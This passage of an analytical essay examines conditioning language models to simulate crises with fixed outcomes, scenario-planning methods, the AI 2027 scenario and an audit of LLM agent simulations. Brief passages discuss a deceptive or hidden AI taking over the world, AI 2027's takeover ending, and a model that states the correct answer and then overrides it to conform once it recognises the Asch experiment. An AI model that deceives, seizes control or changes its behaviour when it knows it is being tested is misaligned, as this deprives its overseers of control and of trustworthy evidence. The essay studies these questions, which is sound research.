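Here $x_{<i}$ is the text so far and $x_i$ is the next token. At the fork in the example, the probability of route A becomes $0.2 \times 0.15 / 0.04 = 0.75$, as before. Many small adjustments like this make the war follow naturally from earlier events, and they are missing when a director only steps in on day ten.

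Calculating the fraction requires the chance of war after every possible next token, which a language model doesn't provide. Some algorithms estimate this chance and can also recover the overall probability of the outcome, but most people who steer a simulation just write the ending into the prompt.

### What a prompt can and cannot fix

Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning*, describes a prompt as a very restricted kind of condition that fixes certain words at certain places in a text, such as "happily ever after" as the last three words. No set of fixed words expresses the condition that a text never involves violence, but discarding the violent texts would still impose it.

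Conditioning on an ending is awkward in practice because the model writes from left to right. Users describe the ending at the top of the document instead, which changes the condition from "the crisis ends in war" to "this document opens by announcing a war". Works of history open like that, but so do thrillers and briefing papers for military exercises, and the model's continuation may draw on any of them. Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that users can condition a model only on observations, never on facts. A report of a war is an observation, and it can have causes other than a war.

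Further training offers another way to condition. Jermyn considers a model that trainers reward for some texts and penalise for straying from its original probabilities. If the training reaches its optimum, the new probabilities are

$$\pi'(x) \propto \pi(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the old probability of text $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each run that ends in war earns a reward of 1, every other run earns nothing, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Each war then gains a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and wars go from 4% of runs to 86%. Because every war gains the same factor, 75% of them still take route A. This is what a well-behaved form of steering looks like on paper. Jermyn warns, though, that rare conditions may need an unrealistic number of samples before the training gets there.

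### When fiction is the likelier explanation

The main difficulty for this view comes from its own supporters. If a model continues from the most likely explanation of its prompt, it may continue a report of an improbable war as if someone had made the report up rather than as if the war had happened.

Hubinger and colleagues show how easily the explanation shifts. They gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, as a real article with that title probably would have at the time. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organisation, the model wrote a text presented as a full solution. The label had changed the kind of document the model was imitating. They couldn't tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt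 at a solution or just an imitation of one.

Future dates make this worse, and almost every simulated forecast has one. Training data contain no real text from after the cutoff, but they do contain text by people pretending to write from the future. *Training goals for large language models* (Treutlein, 2022) points out that a date in the prompt can't distinguish real future text from this pretence. One commenter looked for an example and immediately found a game called Wikipedia Articles from the Future. Treutlein agreed that prompting alone probably wouldn't get a model trained on human writing to produce a genuine textbook from the future.

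In an informal test, Hubinger and colleagues also asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022, including some it had accepted with an earlier date. But its answers were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York even when the report was dated July. They treat the results as only weak evidence that the model took text about the future to be fiction.

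The rarer the outcome, the more damage this does. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) calculate the effect for a more exotic rival explanation, a hidden AI that stages whatever events the user asked for, and the same calculation applies to fiction. If an outcome has probability $x$ in the real world and is certain under the rival explanation, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of the rival explanation by $1/x$.

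Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the crisis text is a thriller, and that thrillers of this sort always end in war. If a real crisis has a 4% chance of ending in war, conditioning on war raises the probability of a thriller to 20%. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability rises to 91%. If just half of such thrillers end in war, the two figures fall only to 11% and 83%.

Fiction then distorts the mix of routes to war. Suppose every thriller ends in a war that starts with a surprise attack during the talks, while 75% of real wars still follow a collapse (route A). The share of wars on route A falls to 60% when real war has a 4% chance, and to 7% when it has a 0.1% chance. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any current model. But the method breaks down once the outcome is rarer than the rival explanation, here fiction, because most of the conditioned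 runs then come from the rival. Such rare outcomes are also the ones people most want to use steering for.

### Worlds that nobody meant to ask for

Fiction is only one of the explanations that can compete with the intended reading of a condition. Hubinger and colleagues consider an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely players were grandmasters, and by 2022 they were almost certainly computers, so the same condition implies a different world depending on the date. They also consider conditioning a model on a nuclear war in 2020 when its training data run to 2022 and contain no such war. The model might continue with an alternative history, but it might also treat the text as a novel or as the result of a deception.

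The same thing can happen in a simulated crisis. If a user asks for a war between two countries that get on well, the most likely explanation may be a coup in one of them. The user would then get twenty stories about a junta, when they wanted to see how the present governments might blunder into war.

If a coup really is the most likely way for such a war to start, the model has answered the question correctly, and the user has learned something, as with the earthquake. A user who wants the present governments to stay in office has to add that to the condition, which makes the condition rarer and fiction a more likely explanation of the text. The main problem is that the user can't tell a sound inference from a bad one by reading the output.

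Commenters on Jermyn's earlier post *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) disagreed about this. One thought that very improbable conditions would mostly lead to worlds that a deceptive AI had taken over. Another asked why that would be more likely than people having simply done something strange. Neither could settle it by argument, because the answer depends on the probabilities a particular model assigns.

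### Do the remedies work?

Hubinger and colleagues expect the fiction problem to be minor in the long run, because users can add evidence to the prompt until fiction is no longer a plausible explanation for it. If the prompt is meant to produce a scientific textbook, it could include sightings of the book on several days other than 1 April, technical reviews, reports from reliable newspapers, and endorsements with cryptographic signatures.

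Genuine evidence can help a model with events after its cutoff. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* describes asking ChatGPT about the US attack on Caracas two days after it happened in January 2026. The chatbot searched the web and answered correctly, although Wired had got a wrong answer to the same prompt. But a war that hasn't happened has no genuine reports, so the designer has to invent them, and a novelist could invent the same reports for a fictional war. Adding another document helps only if that document would turn up more often in a real war than in a made-up one.

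Invented documents strongly affect current models' forecasts. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) wrote fake news articles about companies, sport, politics and the economy, and showed them one at a time to five recent models making forecasts. A single article reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. When asked directly, the models classified the articles as fabricated, but they also classified nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated. A model's judgment of whether a text is fabricated is therefore a poor guide to how the text affects its predictions, which also weakens the earlier test with dated newspapers.

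This is partly good news for anyone who wants to condition a model, because doubts about a document don't stop it from moving the forecasts. But it doesn't show that the forecasts moved by the right amount. The articles were also written to be plausible, which would be harder to do for a sudden war between friendly neighbours.

The opposite approach is to specify less. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn tries to write a believable scenario in which people offer to hand power to an AI. The first draft has all of humanity make the offer. The next has only one country make it and leaves out the country's reasons, because the model will fill in the most probable ones. Lucassen and Hubinger likewise advise using the broadest condition that serves the purpose. For the border crisis, that would mean asking for "an armed conflict this year" instead of "missiles hit the capital on 3 June".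 This advice is sound and takes no extra effort, but it can't make a rare outcome common. It also conflicts with adding more documents, because every extra detail makes the whole condition less probable.

Another proposal is to label every training text with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for an article from a reliable newspaper's site on a date next year, which would rule out parodies on other sites. The labels must be present during training, so someone running a simulation on an existing model can only write a date in the prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models for the current year and by checking whether they preferred "was" or "will" after openings such as "In 1960 there". Prompts with a new date changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied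 by verb tense in only 1.7%. Extra training on texts with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models.

A model can therefore use verb tenses as if the present were around the end of its training data, even when every page of the simulation is dated 2031. Many of the models in the study were small, and verb tense is a narrow measure, so larger models may do better. The experiment also did not test the full proposal, since none of these interventions involved training a model on labelled text from the start.

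Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen. This addresses the cause of the problem, because a request about next month would resemble the model's training task. They admit that most of the training would involve predicting over short intervals, and that skill at predicting the next day may not carry over to the next decade.

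Their last idea for making conditions believable is to filter invented documents through a second model, which passes only those it takes for real. They doubt that this would work, because the filter would have to be as good at spotting fakes as the main model, and some things are easier to check than to fake. Zhang and Stadie's results support this doubt. They used a similar filter to protect forecasts from fake news, and a genuine article with one altered figure got through. Combined with a second defence, the filter also rejected 39% of the genuine news. A designer who relied on such a filter would lose many realistic documents without being sure that the rest were convincing.

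A designer can check this more directly when the outcome is not too rare. In the border crisis, 40 of the 1,000 free runs end in war, and about 30 of those wars follow a collapse of the talks. The designer can write the war into the prompt, generate another batch, and count how many of the new wars follow a collapse. If about 75% do, the prompt has conditioned the model reasonably well, but if only 20% do, it has merely attached a war to ordinary runs. With 40 free wars, the standard error on the 75% is about 7 percentage points, so the check can tell these two cases apart but can't catch a small distortion. It also can't show that real wars start this way, because it compares the model only with itself, and it can't be done at all if none of the free runs ends in war.

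## Second view: a fixed outcome serves planning and says nothing about likelihood

Many planners would see no need to check invented wars against free runs. They want a few wars worked out in enough detail to show where hospital beds would run out or who has the authority to answer an ultimatum at night. This attitude comes from futures studies, where people have written scenarios by hand for decades and mostly insist that a scenario is not a prediction.

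### Three questions about the future

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. They distinguish three categories, each with two types, which FoAM, a network of art and research studios, lists in its notes on scenario methods. Applied to the border crisis, the scheme looks like this:

| Category | Question | Types | In the border crisis |
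|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts; what-if scenarios | How likely is war this year? How likely is it if the talks collapse? |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | External (forces the user can't control); strategic (the user's own moves) | What might the neighbour do? What might follow from each of our options? |
| Normative | How can we reach a specific target? | Preserving (within the present system); transforming (by changing it) | How could we get a settlement under the existing treaties? How could we get one by redrawing the border? |

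A fixed outcome can belong to the first row or the last. On the first view, "a war breaks out on 3 June" is a what-if condition, so an account of the months before it can be right or wrong. A planner who fixes a peace treaty as the target wants a workable route to it, which may be worth knowing even if nobody is likely to take it. A language model could answer both requests with the same kind of text.

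The word "scenario" doesn't help readers tell them apart. Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, although they note that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have objected. They add that one study can mix several types.

### Starting from the end

The standard method for normative scenarios is *backcasting*. The planner chooses a desirable future, works back from it to the present, and asks whether that future is feasible and which policies would lead there. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years and called it a recipe for people who hate to predict.

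Twenty years later Robinson described a newer version in one of two lectures published together (Wilkinson and Robinson, *Beyond the Crises*, 2010). In "first order" backcasting, researchers pick the desirable future themselves. In "second order" backcasting, the public helps to find it:

1. Participants state their goals, such as clean air or affordable housing, without specifying an outcome.
2. They build a scenario, for instance with a computer game that simulates their region, and see where it leads.
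3. They compare the result with their goals. If it falls short, they build another.
4. Once a future fits the goals, it becomes the target, and the group works out how to get there.

This resembles generating runs and keeping only the wanted ones, but the number of rejects can't be used to estimate probability. If a group finds an acceptable future on its tenth attempt, that doesn't mean the future has a one-in-ten chance of happening, because the participants changed their choices after each failure instead of drawing at random.

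Robinson argues for leaving likelihood out of scenarios because the future depends on human choices. Robinson led the scenarios chapter of a major climate assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and recalls that its physical scientists described uncertainty in terms of likelihood, while the scenario writers thought this was wrong for societies of people who make decisions. Robinson says economists can't predict GDP three months ahead, and the emissions scenarios covered a century. The IPCC therefore presented four different worlds, none of them a variant of another. Saglietti (2026) cites Robinson for the claim that futures are a matter of choice as well as likelihood.

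That works only for decisions that the scenario's readers control. A city deciding between railways and motorways doesn't need the probability that it will choose railways. But a government in a border crisis doesn't control what its neighbour does, so it still needs to know how likely each response is. Likewise, a coastal town has to build its sea wall before it knows how much the rest of the world will emit.

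Backcasting has practical weaknesses too. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to explore the range of possible futures separately first, because otherwise the desired future can differ little from the present. It also warns of optimism bias, though the chosen outcome can be a bad one. Kok and colleagues (2011) observe that backcasting scenarios are mostly either optimistic or pessimistic. A planner can, for example, work back from a war to look for points where somebody could have prevented it.

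### Five routes to a world without a nuclear threat

In an essay for the Institute for the Future (IFTF), Jamais Cascio calls avoiding predetermined endings a golden rule of scenario writing, then describes breaking it. In 2015 the N Square Collaborative, a project funded by several large foundations, hired Cascio to help write five scenarios of the year 2045, all of which had to end with the threat of nuclear war gone. The writers asked "how do we get to what we want?" and worked out different routes to that one outcome, instead of asking the usual "what do we do?" and following the answers to different outcomes.

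In one scenario, a nuclear weapon goes off by accident in Jammu and Kashmir, and images of the destruction lead to worldwide dismantlement. In two others, climate disasters lead to disarmament, one through new emergency institutions and the other through fear. In the fourth, countries discard their nuclear weapons because they have something more powerful, such as tungsten rods dropped from orbit. In the last, disarmament follows decades of slow diplomacy, though states may still be hiding a few weapons in pieces, ready for assembly.

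Fixing the outcome was productive here, however likely or unlikely disarmament is. The diplomatic scenario provoked the nuclear specialists most, though it looks the dullest, because the possibility of hidden weapons deters attacks much as real weapons do. The exercise also exposed a problem with the shared end-point, which Cascio later called a mirage because "no nuclear threat" meant something different in each world. Someone who wants disarmament for the sake of peace would presumably reject the world with the tungsten rods.

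Cascio still judges likelihood, ranking the scenario of climate fear as the most plausible and the one with new emergency institutions as the least. Each scenario also came with an analysis of what would make it more or less likely. A foundation deciding which route to fund needs that ranking, which is a rough judgment of how probable each route is given the outcome. Conditioning is supposed to supply this judgment, but five scenarios with one route each can't, because they give every route equal space.

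### What exploration requires

In exploration, the planner starts from several different assumptions instead of a preferred ending, works out where each one leads, and judges the set of futures by how much they differ.

A handful of free runs is a poor way to explore possible futures, since in the border crisis it would probably include no war. A planner would rather see a treaty, a frozen standoff, a coup, a brief clash and a long war, and might get them by varying who governs each country or whether an ally joins in. Two of those five futures involve fighting, but that doesn't mean fighting has a 40% chance. When runs are chosen for their variety or their ending, their frequencies no longer reflect how often each outcome would occur in free runs.

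*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, shows how to do this systematically. CFG chose nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in $2^9 = 512$ ways. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest by similarity, and revised the results with feedback from 20 outside experts. This produced five scenarios, each with two endings.

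The endings can depend on a single uncertain event. In the scenario *Plateau*, a leading company stakes its future on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities and decided not to. It wants policymakers to test a policy against every scenario and see where it fails. For example, a law that makes a few large companies responsible for safety might work well if two or three firms dominate, but do little if anyone can download a capable model.

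The discarded cases also show why the share of scenarios with a given ending doesn't measure how likely that ending is. Ruling out one combination of answers to two questions removes 128 of the 512 cases. CFG left out worlds where powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. Such models always lead to large-scale misuse in these scenarios because of that editorial decision.

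One of CFG's main conclusions is itself a claim about likelihood, that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". This may well be true, and CFG supports it with an argument about what AI can already do. But the ten endings add nothing to that argument, because they were picked for diversity and policy relevance.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* was instead predictive accuracy. The scenario describes, often month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and the one they reached was an AI takeover.

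Afterwards they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful way things could go. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, calls this branch's outcome "utopia (sort of)" in *Our first project*. According to the scenario's *Footnotes*, this branch was harder to write because the team was trying to get a good outcome out of a difficult situation. So the second branch is steered toward a good outcome, while the first is roughly a free run, written by people instead of a model.

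The first branch gives a detailed path that well-informed people found plausible at each step. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credited it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Scott Alexander, who owns that blog, wrote the scenario's prose, so the blog is not a neutral source, but the branch's claims are specific enough for anyone to check against events.

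The branch is one run, so it can't give a probability of takeover. The AI Futures Project also says on its *About Us* page that April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. It has run more than 30 tabletop exercises that start there, with varied endings. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few games escalate to a third world war. Readers could learn more about the team's model of the world from counts of those endings than from one polished story, although the players and the rules would still affect the counts.

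The second branch works as a list of things that would have to go right. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms objects that it contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and calls it an exercise in hope. Even if Harms is right, the branch is useful for planning because it shows which unlikely steps would be needed, and people could work on making them more likely. But it doesn't show that a good outcome is likely. A reader could easily get the impression that two endings presented side by side are equally likely, but the format doesn't imply that.

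The same team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is explicitly "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States makes only good choices while everybody else behaves naturally. This is a sensible way to steer a planning scenario, because it fixes the decisions of the government the plan addresses and leaves the others' reactions as predictions that critics can dispute. One reader argued in the comments that politicians would not have accepted the plan's premises by 2028 and that the team had overlooked a government takeover of the AI companies.

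### Why readers see forecasts anyway

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when human-level AI would arrive. 2027 had been their *mode*, the most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They had included this in a footnote from the start, but evidently too few readers had taken it in.

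The difference matters for any story built by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step. Suppose a project has five stages, each of which independently takes two months with probability 70% and eight months with probability 30%. The most likely single sequence is that nothing goes wrong and the project takes ten months, but the chance of that is only $0.7^5$, or 17%, and the median is 16 months. Harms criticizes *AI 2027* on these grounds, arguing that something unlikely usually does happen and that it can slow things down more than it can speed them up. A language model that always writes the most likely next event will tend to produce histories with similarly few setbacks.

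Psychologists have found that imagining an outcome makes it seem more probable. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll had people imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, a study he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than the others did, though they had learned nothing new about the campaign. The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind.

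Detail makes matters worse. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported a test on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. That is the wrong way round, because every case of the second is also a case of the first:

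$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the longer story easier to believe. A scenario has many such additions. If it contains ten events and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%, however natural each step feels. *AI 2027*, for example, acknowledges that the government contract in its story may not be the most likely way to finance a collaboration, and that the story includes it in order to be specific.

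Readers can also make the opposite mistake of judging an ending unlikely because the story leading to it is unlikely. The ending is always at least as probable as the whole story, and often much more so, because other routes may lead to it. Showing that the events of *AI 2027* are unlikely to happen in that order does not show that an AI takeover is unlikely.

Language models presumably increase both risks, because they can write fifty detailed war scenarios, with dates and ministers' names, in the time a planning team needs to write half of one.

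### The planners' reply

In the other 2010 lecture, Angela Wilkinson, a former member of Shell's scenario team, answers for the planners, arguing that demanding probabilities does harm of its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks tested themselves against extreme events from the past but didn't question assumptions such as endless growth. The UK's financial regulator had a scenario of a bank in trouble but dropped it as too improbable. Wilkinson thinks scenarios are valuable because they make people think through uncomfortable "what if" questions, and that people can use a low probability as an excuse to avoid those questions.

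This is a fair warning about probabilities from a faulty model, but it is weak evidence against using probabilities at all. People remember the rejected scenario only because of the crisis that followed. Regulators presumably also reject many scenarios that never come close to happening, and people don't discuss those.

Wilkinson's own practice offers a better defence. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote two incompatible stories about the aftermath of the crisis and presented them as two pairs of spectacles, each bringing different assumptions into view. Participants at a conference in Kiel found the two equally plausible. If imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier, two stories with opposite outcomes should at least pull the reader in opposite directions. A set of twenty simulated crises that all end in war lacks this protection, because every one makes war easier to imagine. A planner who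 uses such a set could add some peaceful runs from the same starting point with almost no extra effort.

How much a planner can do without probabilities depends on the decision. If the scenarios show that two ministries have incompatible evacuation plans, fixing the plans costs little and helps in floods as well as wars. But whether an expensive measure is worth taking can depend on how likely war is. Suppose a stockpile costs €1 million, would prevent €50 million of losses in a war, and is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of war is above 2%. The planner may have got the idea of a stockpile from the simulated wars, but has to get the probability from another source.

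## Third view: a steered simulation returns what its designers put in

On the third view, what happens in a steered simulation often comes from the prompt rather than from how the simulated crisis developed. If the designers prompt the agents to distrust foreigners and the agents do, the run only repeats the prompt. It doesn't show how likely a war is, and it doesn't show much about how one would start. A planner who searches simulated wars for weak points would therefore often be wrong to assume that talks failed, or a city panicked, because of earlier events in the crisis.

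*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It audits 576 simulation studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026 to determine whether the group behaviour came from the agents' interactions or from the set-up. It also reruns five of the experiments with the suspected causes removed. Its criticism applies to simulations used to support claims about people, not to those built to display a chosen behaviour for a game or demonstration.

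### Six requirements

PIMMUR stands for six requirements that the auditors think a simulation of human society should meet. The last column gives the share of studies that met each one.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another, for example in age, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
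| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts give agents what they need for the task without pushing them toward a behaviour | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents don't know the study's hypothesis, design or criteria | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people, not only on a theoretical model | 36.1% |

These percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge. The auditors suspect that many of those studies have unreported faults, so they treat the figures as upper limits. Only 14 studies met all six requirements, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one.

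The 91.1% figure covers different kinds of faults. Only two of the requirements, Minimal-Control and Unawareness, concern steering. A study that fails only on Realism may not have steered its agents at all, because it fails when nobody has compared its results with real people.

### Instructions that contain the result

Minimal-Control separates what agents need in order to take part from what tells them how to behave. In a simulation of how rumours spread, agents need the instruction "interact with neighbors", but they don't need to be told to show confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Under the auditors' rule, an instruction is a violation if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. In the border crisis, "choose one of these six actions" would be allowed, but "respond firmly to provocation"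 would be a violation if the study went on to report that governments respond firmly to provocation.

The most accurate way to apply this rule is to delete the sentence and rerun the simulation, which nobody could do for 576 studies. The auditors instead gave six current language models each study's prompts and goal, and had them classify whether the prompts steered agents toward that goal. On average, the models classified 50.6% of the studies as steered.

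The judges disagreed widely, however. GPT-5.6 Terra passed only 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. The auditors measured how well the models agreed with human judgments on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The mean was 0.49, which is only moderate agreement, and individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. The two people who supplied the human judgments had also developed the principles.

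Some of the disagreement arose because the models tended to object when a prompt gave agents personalities, although their instructions allowed this and the human judges considered it necessary for a varied population. The pass rates above also counted a study as failing if the six models split evenly. Steering instructions are probably common, since even the most lenient judge objected to 27% of the studies, but "half" is a rough estimate that depends heavily on the choice of judges.

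### Experiments that models can name

A prompt with no steering instructions can still reveal what a study is about. Models have trained on accounts of famous experiments, so an agent that recognises one might simply repeat the textbook result from its training data.

To measure this, the auditors showed the same six models the prompts from each study. They then told the models to forget the instructions in them, work out the experiment's design, and name the social phenomenon under study. Three models marked 65.2% of the answers correct. The six models differed much less on this task, each recognising between 60% and 72% of the studies. Recognition depended mostly on the subject. The models identified 95% of simulations of bargaining games, 62% of those about markets and prices, and 8% of those about crowd movement.

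In a pilot with 39 papers and earlier models such as GPT-4o, the rate was 50.8%. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That seems likely, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so the change in models may not explain the whole increase.

A more serious limitation is that the test's question presupposes that there is an experiment to identify. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it otherwise, and may not behave differently if it does. The 65.2% therefore measures an opportunity for steering, and only an experiment on behaviour can show how much steering takes place.

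### Five experiments run again

For the reruns, the auditors picked studies that had released complete code, made claims about human behaviour, and failed either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. The reruns therefore show how removing a fault can affect a study's results, but not how many of the 576 studies would have different results.

*From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which simulates the spread of fake news, is the clearest case. In the auditors' rerun, two of 30 agents started with a false story. Each round, every agent talked to three others, reflected on what it had heard and decided whether to believe the story. The original prompt included a statement that humans often show confirmation bias and an instruction that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency". After 20 rounds, 56.1% of agents believed the story, compared with 32.8% when the auditors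 deleted that instruction. A gap of 16 percentage points remained when they reworded the prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

The instruction clearly affected the result but didn't determine it. The designers told agents to favour what they already believed, which should have protected sceptics' views as well as believers', and never told anyone to accept the story. The share of believers also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. In this case the designers wrote the instruction, but they could only learn the size of its effect by running the simulation.

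The lower figure doesn't show how many people would believe the story either, because removing the designer's instruction leaves the inclinations the model learned in training, which may be no closer to human ones. Without the instruction, agents often asked for independent verification or relied on what the model had learned in training. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, nearly every run ended in universal disbelief within five rounds. Chuang and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents*. Their agents converged on scientifically accurate views, which limited their use for studying resistance to the consensus on climate change. Opinions fragmented only after the researchers induced confirmation bias.

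#### Friends and enemies

The second rerun concerns social balance, psychologist Fritz Heider's theory based on rules such as "the enemy of an enemy is a friend". Three people are in balance if all are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A looser version also allows three mutual enemies. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, told each agent the others' attitudes toward one another and asked it to update its own. In the auditors' version, agents had names and personalities, talked in a group, and had to infer who was a friend or an enemy. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

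The auditors attribute most of the drop to agents no longer recognising the theory. But they changed several things at once, including having agents describe their opinions in free text, which a program then sorted into positive and negative. When the auditors introduced some of the changes step by step, conversation alone made almost no difference. The drop appeared once they added personalities and stopped telling agents about the other relationships. That last change removes the clue to Heider's theory, but it also removes the information an agent needs to follow Heider's rules. Even an agent that knows the theory can't take sides between two enemies if it doesn't know they are enemies.

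The baseline is doubtful too. The audit reports it as 60.73% of 640 runs, but no whole number of runs out of 640 gives that percentage. The figure is exactly the average of six settings that Cisneros-Velarde reported for the same model, Llama 3 70B. These ranged from 18.75% to 100%, depending on whether the prompt was worded in terms of relationships, appraisals or opinions, and on which ties the agents compared. The audit's prompt is about opinions, and the two opinion settings gave 18.75% and 26.88%. The redesign produced more balance than either. The auditors appear to have compared their version with an average of unlike conditions, so the 26-point fall is weak evidence that hiding the theory reduces balance.

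Cisneros-Velarde's own results are better evidence for the third view. With everything else the same, asking about an agent's "opinion" instead of its "appraisal" cut the rate of balance from 100% to 18.75%. The auditors also found direct evidence that agents in the original version recognized Heider's theory, because they cited it in their reasoning. When the theory was hidden, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically noticed the tension and stayed friends with both.

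#### Messages, majorities and popularity

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had simulated the telephone game, in which 15 agents pass a message along a chain in their own words. The prompt told the agents to do this "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the meaning drifted significantly faster over 100 chains. The auditors add that they found no statistically significant difference between this drift and that of agents told to be as *inaccurate* as possible (P = 0.079), though this doesn't show that the two are the same. Whether the phrase is a fault depends on who the agents represent. An embassy relaying an ultimatum tries to be accurate, so a simulated embassy should have that instruction, but a simulated gossip perhaps shouldn't.

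Herd behaviour shrank as well. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had shown an agent a multiple-choice question with a summary of other agents' answers, and counted how often it switched from its own answer. In the redesign, the agent discussed the question with the others instead. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high in the original version. If 30% of agents switched after a discussion, about 40% would switch after seeing the summary. The reduction is moderate, and the two versions represent different situations. People learn others' opinions from conversation, but also from opinion polls and product ratings, which are much like the original prompt.

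In the last experiment, the original pattern still appeared. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) had agents join a social network one at a time and choose friends from a list showing everyone's number of connections. A few agents became extremely popular, as happens in real networks. Because the list told newcomers who was popular, the prompt could have supplied this result. The auditors therefore hid the numbers and had each newcomer chat with every existing member, then choose friends based on one-sentence impressions. A few agents still collected a very large share of the friendships. The exponent describing the network's inequality was 2.13, compared with 1.90 in the original version, a difference well within the margin of error.

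That margin was wide because the auditors simulated only 300 agents instead of the original 2,500, since running so many conversations is expensive. Still, the result counts against the broadest form of the third view. Even when a prompt contains an obvious cue to the outcome, the outcome can also occur without that cue.

According to the audit's abstract, the reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under its principles, but the figures mostly show effects that got smaller. At least four of the reruns used models from 2023 and 2024, whereas the 65.2% recognition rate comes from models released in 2026. So the audit doesn't test whether recognising an experiment changes the behaviour of the models that are best at it.

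### Does knowing the purpose change what agents do?

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, a person says which of three lines matches a fourth, after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. Bose gave three language models the same task, with a prompt that either named the Asch experiment or presented the task as routine.

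The models almost never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 0% to 83.3%. The model would state the correct answer and then override it to follow the group. The two other models, both from Meta's Llama family, stayed below 1%. In a version with made-up strings of symbols instead of lines, gpt-oss-120B conformed 39.2% of the time, so part of the effect seems to depend on the familiar form of the task.

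The label made no difference for another bias, anchoring, which is the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. Whether or not the prompt named the bias, gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when it knew the true quantity and followed it almost completely when the quantity was invented. A clue to the purpose can therefore determine the whole result in one experiment with one model and have no effect elsewhere. Bose also points out that the name "Asch conformity experiment" may work as an instruction to conform, and the study didn't test whether a model reacts the same way when it has to guess the purpose.

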